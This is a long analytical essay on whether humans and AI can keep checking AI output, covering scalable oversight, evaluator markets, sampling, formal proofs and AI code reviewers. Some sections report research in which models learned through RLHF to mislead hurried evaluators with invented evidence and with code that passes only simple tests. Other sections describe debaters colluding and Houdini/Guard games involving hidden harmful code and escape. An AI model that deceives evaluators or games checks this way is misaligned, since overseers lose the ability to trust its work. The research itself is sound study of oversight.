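When people rarely find anything, they give up sooner and more readily say that nothing is there. The last column shows that fewer faults still get through in total when the producer makes fewer of them, even though the checker catches a smaller share. The lower catch rate becomes dangerous when the rare faults are much worse than the common ones, for example if an AI system writes excellent code but very occasionally inserts a security hole.

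Some of the laboratory effect came from haste. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that it mostly disappeared when people could take back an answer they had given too fast. But it also occurs among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cancer cases into radiologists' normal screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a set where half had cancer.

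These are all visual tasks, whereas a reviewer looking for a logical error in a program has to reason about what the program does. There is hardly any research on whether rarity has the same effect on this kind of review. The experiment would be easy to run by giving two groups of programmers the same faulty changes, mixed with many sound changes for one group and few for the other.

Good design can also outweigh these weaknesses. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, in which AI helped radiologists read the scans. The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and did 44% less reading. The AI decided which scans needed a second radiologist, so human attention went to the cases most likely to need it.

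### Keeping checkers competent

Many good checkers have never done the work they check. *The New Yorker*'s fact-checkers do not need to be able to write a profile, and few people think a food critic must have run a kitchen. A fact-checker's main skills are finding documents and questioning people, which are quite different from writing. But a code reviewer has to follow the program's logic, which is also most of what a programmer does. The idea that people must keep producing to check well is therefore more plausible for code than for facts.

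Sport offers a rare direct test of whether doing a task helps people judge it. In *Action Anticipation and Motor Resonance in Elite Basketball Players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) showed people films of free throws that stopped before the ball reached the basket. Professional players predicted whether the shot would go in earlier and more accurately than coaches and sports journalists who had watched about as many free throws, so the players had learned something from playing that they could not have learned from watching alone. The comparison with code is loose because the players were apparently reading the movements of the shooter's body. No one seems to have compared programmers with people who have only reviewed programs.

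Deliberate practice has better support. Airports already mix artificial images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage, so screeners see threats more often and find out at once when they miss an artificial one. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people alert during the following period with few targets. A software company could do the same by planting known faults in some of the changes it sends to reviewers, provided it kept those faults from reaching customers. This would also give it a measure of how well its reviewers check, which almost no company has.

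*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) proposes similar training for students, who would repeatedly give work to an AI agent and check the result. It argues that students who have never caught an agent being confidently wrong "have learned deference" rather than verification. The plan is sensible for a course, but the paper doesn't test whether graduates catch more faults. Catalini and colleagues recommend replacing junior jobs entirely with simulation, which is equally untested outside fields such as aviation and surgery.

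AI might also help to train the people who will check it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with an AI detection system later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. A much bigger experiment, *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the effect depends on the tool's design. It tested GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students practising mathematics. In a later exam taken without AI, students who had used an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did about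 as well as those who had practised without AI.

Rotation between producing and checking is the simplest remedy, and Google's engineers, who all write and review code, already practise it. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people supervise an automated system in a flight simulation and gave some of them ten minutes of manual control partway through. Those people were better at spotting the system's failures afterwards. The experiment measured attention within a single session, so it does not show how much people need to produce to stay competent over several years. Rotation also costs more as AI improves, because a firm has to pay people to write code that an agent could write for almost nothing.

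## What scalable oversight assumes about human evaluators

AI companies can't pay people to read everything their models write, so they apply a small number of human judgements to a very large amount of output. An increase in output therefore affects training and testing much less than it affects code review, but a mistaken judgement is applied as widely as a correct one.

### How human judgement enters training and testing

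In training with human feedback, a model writes two or more answers to the same request and an evaluator picks the better one. That choice is a preference label. The company then fits a reward model, a second AI model that predicts evaluators' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula turns two scores into the chance that an evaluator would prefer answer A to answer B:

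P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being the one an evaluator prefers, and a lead of one point raises that chance to 73%. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores until these chances match the evaluators' labels as closely as possible. The company then trains the first model to write answers that get high scores, and nobody reads most of those answers.

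The number of people involved can be small. About 40 contractors did the labelling for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, and OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three standards an answer can meet. It can be correct, though establishing this often takes several experts with no time limit. It can satisfy one evaluator who has a few minutes. Or it can get a high score from a reward model that imitates such evaluators. Companies want correct answers but train their models on the reward model's scores, so training can reward errors that evaluators tend to overlook.

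Companies also use human judgement when they test a finished model. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. Several experts label the same set of answers without seeing each other's labels, to test whether they can apply the standards consistently. An AI judge then labels the set, and if it agrees with the experts well enough, it grades far more answers than they could. To pass, it needs an F1 score above 0.70, and it could score about that by finding 70% of the faulty answers while being wrong about 30% of those it flags. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges now also supply reward signals for training, as a "scalable proxy for human preference".

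After a model's release, people can audit a random sample of its outputs or approve each output before anyone uses it, as in code review.

### Four methods and the people they need

The term "scalable oversight" originally referred to the problem of supervising an AI system with too little time to check all its work. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot whose owner would ideally spend hours inspecting its work. The owner can't do this after every training run, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it may learn to hide the mess under a rug. They asked how to make the best use of a "limited oversight budget". Later researchers added the problem that evaluators may not understand the work even if they have plenty of time.

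*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Asked where the judge should go on holiday, one might propose Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the Alaska debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to consider the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, not every argument about both places.

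Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. Suppose one debater gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. The opponent says which half of the range contains the error, then which half of that half, and after about 20 steps the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which "AI Safety via Debate" says researchers must test for each kind of question.

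Recursive reward modelling uses AI models trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate harder ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take an evaluator too long, so other models summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters' development. People train these models with ordinary feedback, then use them to help judge the novels. They can repeat the procedure with harder tasks, doing a smaller share of the evaluation each time.

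In AI-written critiques, a model lists possible flaws in an answer, and a person decides which are real. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw such critiques.

Sandwiching is a way to test methods like these. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then score the result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues hope that sandwiching will eventually give researchers enough confidence in a method that "we will no longer need the experts".

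| Method | How many people? | How skilled? | When do they judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | One or more judges for a sample of debates; a reward model can judge the rest | Less skilled than the debaters, but able to follow the decisive point | During training |
| Recursive reward modelling | Some at every stage, doing a shrinking share of the work | Able to judge the assistants' work and combine it into a verdict | During training, at each stage |
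| AI-written critiques | At least one for each labelled answer | Able to tell a real flaw from a false alarm | During training or testing |
| Sandwiching | A group of non-experts and a few experts | Both ordinary people and specialists | Non-experts throughout, experts at the end |

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) give the clearest estimate of how many human evaluators might be needed. They could not rule out a need for "thousands to tens of thousands of people" making millions to tens of millions of short judgements. That is a large workforce, but it would not have to grow in proportion to the amount of text or code that AI produces.

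### Four assumptions about evaluators

Scalable oversight methods assume that there are enough competent evaluators, that these evaluators pay attention, and that their judgement is independent of the system they are judging.

Leike and colleagues openly state a version of the assumption about competence, writing that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They give the example of research papers, whose quality "a large network of peer reviewers" routinely assesses. But nearly all peer reviewers are researchers who write papers themselves. Judging a paper may well be easier than writing one, but it may still require experience in writing papers.

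Irving and Askell did not take judges' competence for granted. They suspected that debate would correct the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the biases of those below it. They wanted psychologists to find out whether people are above it, and suggested selecting and training "superjudges". They also expected the results to stay useful as AI changed, because "The algorithms may change; humans will not." If evaluators lost skill, that assumption would be wrong, and a group once above the threshold could fall below it.

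*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a different problem with competence. Most methods break a hard question into easier ones and assume that one person can answer each of them correctly. But some of these easier questions, such as how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming, still require judgement, and experts may disagree about the answers.

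The founding papers treat the number of evaluators as a question of cost. "AI safety via debate" (Irving et al.) notes that "human time is expensive" and proposes training a model to predict the judges' verdicts. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (Leike et al.) asks whether researchers can collect enough labels "within a realistic budget". Neither paper considers that the supply of qualified evaluators could shrink because AI does the work people used to learn from.

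The assumption that evaluators stay attentive gets the least discussion. Bowman et al. define their experts as people who will make "a good-faith effort", which excludes inattentive evaluators by definition. Irving et al. worry that judges may believe what they want to hear, and suggest taking a majority vote. But a judge without that bias can still become careless after approving a thousand good answers in a row.

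The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how accurate the judges are and whether they make their mistakes independently. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 43% of the time. If the judges all make the same mistakes, their majority is no more accurate than a single judge.

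Evaluators can lose their independence in several ways. Under recursive reward modelling, people rely on summaries by earlier AI models, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors grow from one stage to the next. In debate, the AI models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. Evaluators may also hand their work to an AI without telling anyone. If an evaluator asks a chatbot which answer is better, the company gets the chatbot's judgement instead of the human one it paid for. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers in a small study had used a language model for a summarising task.

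### What happened when people judged

Most experiments with human judges use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The judge can't read the story, or has too little time to finish it, while the people or AI models advising the judge have the whole text.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) tested debates between humans. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debates between AIs. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% without one, according to the summary in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

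The study by Khan and colleagues also suggests that debate may keep working as AI becomes more persuasive. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate, so having an opponent seems to protect the judge from being misled.

An earlier pair of experiments found no significant benefit from debates of one or two turns. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the explanations Michael and colleagues gave for why their result differed. Their debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, and the judge could ask questions. Their judges also could not see the story at all, whereas judges in the earlier experiments had a short time to read it.

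Irving and Askell also saw judges do better when they could ask questions. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, the non-expert judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, each judge could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side. But in Khan and colleagues' experiment, letting judges comment between rounds made little difference to their accuracy.

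These results are encouraging about judges who lack information, but they are much weaker evidence about judges who lack ability. Anyone who reads English can understand a quotation from a short story once a debater points to it, whereas a person who has never programmed might not understand the decisive line of code however clearly two debaters discussed it.

Debate can also fail on harder material, because a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a protocol that, under certain conditions, lets the honest debater win without needing far more computing power than the dishonest one. The result is a mathematical proof and doesn't show how well human judges would follow such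 a debate.

Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler kind of help, in which people could freely question an AI chatbot. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question and, in a second task, answered exam questions from a collection called MMLU.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result by the AI alone | 66% | 67% |
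| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Majority vote of people with the AI, weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the AI did clearly better than people or the AI alone, but not as well as experts. They were also overconfident. When the group vote gave the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answers were right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

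The experiment needed non-experts, so the researchers reasonably excluded one participant from each group who did too well without help. One scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the stories. Each did better alone than the remaining group of four did with AI assistance. With only ten participants and 100 questions per test, this could be partly luck, but it is a reason not to treat an AI assistant as a full replacement for able evaluators.

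The more recent *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports less encouraging results from two experiments in which people judged answers from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. The methods tested had no overall advantage. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong, but people who did their own research online became more confident in the AI's answers even when those were wrong. The researchers also reanalysed earlier, more positive results and concluded that these were probably due in part to people knowing things the AI did not. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

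### Training a model to get past its evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a company trains a model on the approval of hurried evaluators. They trained small language models with human feedback in the usual way and had people judge answers from before and after the training. The 35 people who judged answers about stories had three minutes for each answer, and the ten students who judged computer programs had ten minutes for each program. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements.

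| Task | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | Up by 18.3 points |

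After training, the models gave answers that people approved more often, although the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. On the stories, the models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. When the models were trained with the reward model made for this task, people misjudged their answers more than half the time.

The programming result shows how this happens. In a pilot, the students usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs. The researchers imitated this in training by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its task. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones and were more difficult to read.

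The experiment used far smaller models than current ones, and a company could give evaluators more time or better tests, so the figures don't predict how often evaluators accept wrong answers today. But the experiment shows why a lack of attention or skill does more harm in training than in an ordinary check. A code reviewer who never tries difficult inputs misses faults already in the code, while an evaluator who does the same when labelling training data teaches the model to produce faults of that kind.

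We also have little evidence about how these methods perform in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production, and no known research on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research.

### Overseeing a more capable system

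In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They set language models against each other in four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". In one game, Houdini hides a harmful feature in a program and Guard inspects the code.

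They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player wins half the time against an equal and 9% of the time against someone rated 400 points higher. Each model has a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game. The researchers use these ratings to see whether general ability helps the attacker or the defender more. In the hidden-code game it helped the attacker more, mostly because more capable models wrote working harmful code more often, not because they hid it better. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judges.

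The paper then calculates what would happen if people used a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would give 51% overall. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. The estimated chance of overseeing a model 400 points stronger, using the best number of steps for each game, was as follows:

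| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the secret killer in a group) | 13.5% |
| Hidden code | 10.0% |
| Wargame (stopping an AI from escaping) | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is not as good as it looks, because a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time.

No people took part in the games, so these numbers don't measure human oversight. The models also deceived only because they were told to, and the games were much simpler than real work. The formula is still useful for thinking about evaluators because it treats a loss of skill in the checker and a gain in the producer as equivalent. A checker who starts level with a system and falls 100 points behind goes from a 50% chance of success to 36%, whether the system improved or the checker got worse. AI systems have been improving quickly and people lose skill slowly, if at all,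 so most of any widening in the gap will probably come from AI improving.

### The market for expert evaluators

AI companies hire evaluators directly and have been spending much more on them. If the supply of evaluators depended only on how many people employers needed for ordinary work, it might already be shrinking.

The best figures are for Mercor, a company that recruits lawyers, doctors, scientists and other specialists to write training material for AI models and grade their answers. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to Zhidongxi's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which comes to roughly $410 million for those six months.

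At an assumed average of $100 an hour, this would buy 4.1 million hours of work, the equivalent of about 4,100 full-time jobs. If the contractors spent all of that time on five-minute judgements, they could make about 49 million, which is on the scale of the tens of millions that Irving and Askell thought might be necessary. The true number is lower because the contractors also write tasks and grading guides, but Mercor is only one of several such companies. The total number of evaluators therefore doesn't look like the main obstacle to training with human feedback.

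The market has kept growing since then. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*), and it plans to open an office in Asia (The Information, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He was announcing the investment, so he had an incentive to be optimistic, but the revenue so far supports his claim.

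In October recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to grade and teach AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Bowman and colleagues' participants in 2022 worked through a company that paid at least $20 an hour. Because the workers differ, the two rates don't show how much pay for the same work has risen, but they do fit a shift from labels that any careful reader can provide to labels that require a professional.

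High pay for experts is good evidence against a simple version of the worry, in which human checking declines because nobody will pay for it. It fits the argument that cheap production makes good judgement more valuable. It also gives experts a reason to keep their knowledge up to date.

But the spending reflects current demand for expert judgement and doesn't show whether anyone is training the next generation of experts. A lawyer who earns $400 an hour from an AI company learned the job at a law firm or in a public office, and Mercor doesn't have to replace that training. High pay might eventually draw more people into these professions, but only if they can still find somewhere to learn.

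The boom may not last either. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in early 2026 came from companies that build AI models. In July, Mercor bought a start-up that makes simulated software environments, where models can learn from whether a task succeeds instead of from a person's opinion. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, so even a business built on human expertise relies heavily on AI.

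Depending on a few customers can also affect evaluators' independence. Evaluators who grade answers for training work for the company that makes the model, much as auditors work for the companies they audit. This probably does little harm in training, because flattering grades would leave the company with a worse model. It would matter more if the company also paid these evaluators to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

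### How many checks a random sample needs

An AI company doesn't need to check a fixed share of its output to learn how often the output is faulty. The number of random checks it needs depends on the fault rate and the precision it wants:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the fault rate, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. With a fault rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, the number of checks needed, n, is 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,500. The formula does not include the amount of output, so about 1,500 checks are enough for either ten million or ten billion answers.

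Rare failures are much harder to find. If one output in 100,000 fails disastrously, the chance that n random checks find no such failure is (1 − 0.00001)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. The table assumes that each check takes ten minutes and the checker earns $400 an hour.

| Purpose | Outputs checked | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 1% fault rate to within half a point | 1,500 | 250 | $100,000 |
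| Have a 95% chance of meeting a 1-in-100,000 failure | 300,000 | 50,000 | $20 million |
| Approve each of 10 million outputs | 10 million | 1.7 million | $670 million |
| Approve each of 100 million outputs | 100 million | 17 million | $6.7 billion |

The work of checking grows with the volume of output only when people must approve every output. A small team could audit for common faults however much AI produces, and a rich company could afford to look for rare ones. Training is similar because a reward model fitted to a limited set of labels can score any number of answers. It needs more labels when models take on new kinds of task, but not when they just produce more of the same kind. The fall in review coverage at software companies is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to evaluators in AI training.

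Both calculations assume that the checker recognises every fault and never raises a false alarm, so they do not account for a loss of skill. If the true fault rate is 1% and auditors miss 40% of the faults, they will report a rate of about 0.6%, with a margin of error of 0.4 points, and the true rate will lie just outside their range. Checking ten times as many outputs would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate. False alarms can distort the result even more. If the same auditors also wrongly reject 2% of the sound outputs, they will report a fault rate of about 2.6%.

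Auditors who recognise only half of rare failures need 600,000 checks instead of 300,000. People are also most likely to miss something when it almost never appears. If the auditors don't understand the kind of failure, such as a subtle security hole in code that none of them could have written, they won't find it however many checks they do.

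## How far AI checkers can stand in for human ones

An AI checker does not lose concentration after a thousand correct answers, and a company that needs more checking can run more copies. If these checkers were as good as skilled people, a shortage of human checking capacity would do little harm. They come closest on tasks where a correct result can be defined exactly, and are weakest where even experts have to rely on judgement.

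### The case for substitution

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand can take 24 divisions, one for each prime number up to 89, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. A formal proof spells out every step in a precise language, such as Lean or Rocq, and a fairly small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The proof checker is ordinary software, so it does not share an AI model's blind spots.

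Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI models can safely write proofs because the proof checker rejects any proof with an invented step, and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

A proof also covers more than a test, which shows only that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* describes bugs from real projects where the project's tests could not distinguish the faulty code from the corrected version. A formal specification, which states exactly what the program must do, could tell them apart.

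Few people used to write formal proofs because they took so long. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that putting OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow into a formal language by hand would take 132,800 hours of work. OpenAI did it with AI in 17 hours. Cook compares hours of labour with elapsed hours, and he guessed how much harder a research paper is to formalise than a textbook, but the saving is enormous even if his total is ten times too high.

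This is an exception to Catalini and colleagues' model, in which the cost to verify stays tied to human time. Where a proof is possible, much of that cost falls with the price of computing. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* goes further and argues that human effort can stay constant however much AI produces. People write one generator that supplies the specification for every task of a certain type, and machines verify each result. Its example is translation from Rocq into Lean, where the company achieved a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. Translation suits the method unusually well because the requirement is always that the new version mean the same as the old one.

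### Proofs for 123 libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a joint project with Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of ready-made code that other programs use). For comparison, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took experts 20 person-years.

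The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzing can't try every input, since even a ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the test programs fail. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, but people don't have to read them because the proof checker verifies them.

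People still have to understand what the proofs cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, which are checks that programmers write into the code. An image library could return the wrong picture every time without any of these faults. The proofs do not directly cover the same library compiled for the non-RISC-V chips in most phones and laptops.

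So somebody still has to decide whether the proved property is the one they want. That was easier in this project because developers had already written the fuzz tests and almost every user wants software not to crash. But a requirement such as "refund each customer only once" is specific to one business, and someone there has to state it.

### Whether the proof is about the right thing

AI can write specifications too, but a proof may then establish very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) studied programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against written conditions on its results. They reran a published method with the model Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of simple coding tasks, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no such condition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately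 written specification. For most of the accepted programs, the verifier had confirmed properties such as that the program would eventually stop, but not that its answer was right.

A promise can also be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that rejected any program whose promises did not refer to a specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs in one set of tasks and 14.8% in another failed tests that the AI had not seen. Faulty tests could account for some of these failures, but the tasks were fairly simple and clearly described, and requirements in real projects are usually vaguer.

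*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports a more favourable result on a different benchmark, where Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems. Stricter automatic scoring, applied only to the part of the benchmark that was free of errors, accepted 81.3%. AI models can therefore often write a good specification. But a model that misunderstands a request may put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the specification, and the proof will then succeed anyway.

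Having a person read the specification is a sensible safeguard and usually much less work than reading the code. Mathematicians sometimes have an even easier check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that when AI agents produced a formal proof of the theorem, a program compared the statement they had proved with the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Few software projects have a trusted specification to compare theirs with.

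A correct specification is still not enough if the proof depends on a faulty assumption. In February 2026 Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the maker of a formally verified cryptographic library, wrote that the library had given its users wrong outputs. The bug was in a lower layer that the library depended on. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) responded for the maker that it was revising its documentation to explain more clearly what it had verified and what it had assumed, but most users of a verified library will never read that documentation.

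Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. Their employer sells help with those choices, but the failures described here support their conclusion. The shift also changes which people are needed. Someone deciding what a payment system must never do needs to know about payments and think precisely about unusual cases, but may need less skill at reading long stretches of code.

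### AI reviewers in real projects

Most code has no formal specification, so companies also use AI models that read a change and comment on it as a colleague would. Duma and colleagues found that AI alone had reviewed 59% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the share was 58% for agent-written ones and 53% for human-written ones, so these projects relied on AI reviewers almost as much for human-written code.

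Developers act on many of the comments AI reviewers make in some settings. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan and colleagues, 2024) studied an AI reviewer at a manufacturing company and found that developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved. But the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. A high resolution rate also doesn't show that the comments were important, since a developer may accept a trivial suggestion because that is quicker than arguing. Duma and colleagues cite an analysis of over 22,000 AI comments on GitHub, in which comments with concrete code suggestions were more likely to lead to changes.

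It is harder to establish what AI reviewers miss. Research that Duma and colleagues summarise found automated reviewers more reliable on simple changes than on those that require understanding the wider codebase. Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested GitHub Copilot's review feature on code with known vulnerabilities and found that it often missed serious ones while commenting on style and spelling. Both findings concern tools much weaker than those of late 2026, which find vulnerabilities that human experts missed for years.

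*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, the largest study of the effect on quality, covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. Reviews that involved AI agents reached a decision faster, especially if an agent started the review or several agents took part. Review quality did not improve, but this is compatible with substitution, because a project benefits if it gets the same quality with less human effort. The flat rate of reversed changes at the company He and colleagues studied is also compatible with substitution. Neither result comes from an experiment, so the projects may have differed in other ways.

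AI checkers are also very good at finding problems that people must then confirm. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives figures for an Anthropic model that searched 281 open-source projects.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities the model reported | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
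| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixes added to the projects | 97 |

The firms confirmed 91% of the reports they reviewed. At that rate, the 21,119 unreviewed reports would include about 19,200 real vulnerabilities and 1,900 false alarms, although the reviewed reports may not have been typical. As at curl, people also have to decide how serious each real vulnerability is, so an AI that finds many of them can greatly increase the demand for human checkers.

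### When checkers share their mistakes

Adding a second AI reviewer seems a cheap way to catch what the first one missed. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. If each checker misses a share p of all flaws, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss flaws independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The table shows the result when each checker misses 20%.

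| Correlation (ρ) | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Two checkers can have correlated errors without having anything in common, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a third of flaws are subtle, and each checker misses 60% of these and none of the others. Each then misses 20% of all flaws. Both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the subtle flaws, or 12% of all flaws, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. With a third such checker, all three would miss 7.2% of flaws, compared with 0.8% for three fully independent checkers.

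AI models also share training data and methods, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The 60% can't be used as ρ in the formula because it covers only cases in which both models were wrong. The correlation between AI code reviewers remains largely unmeasured.

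In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

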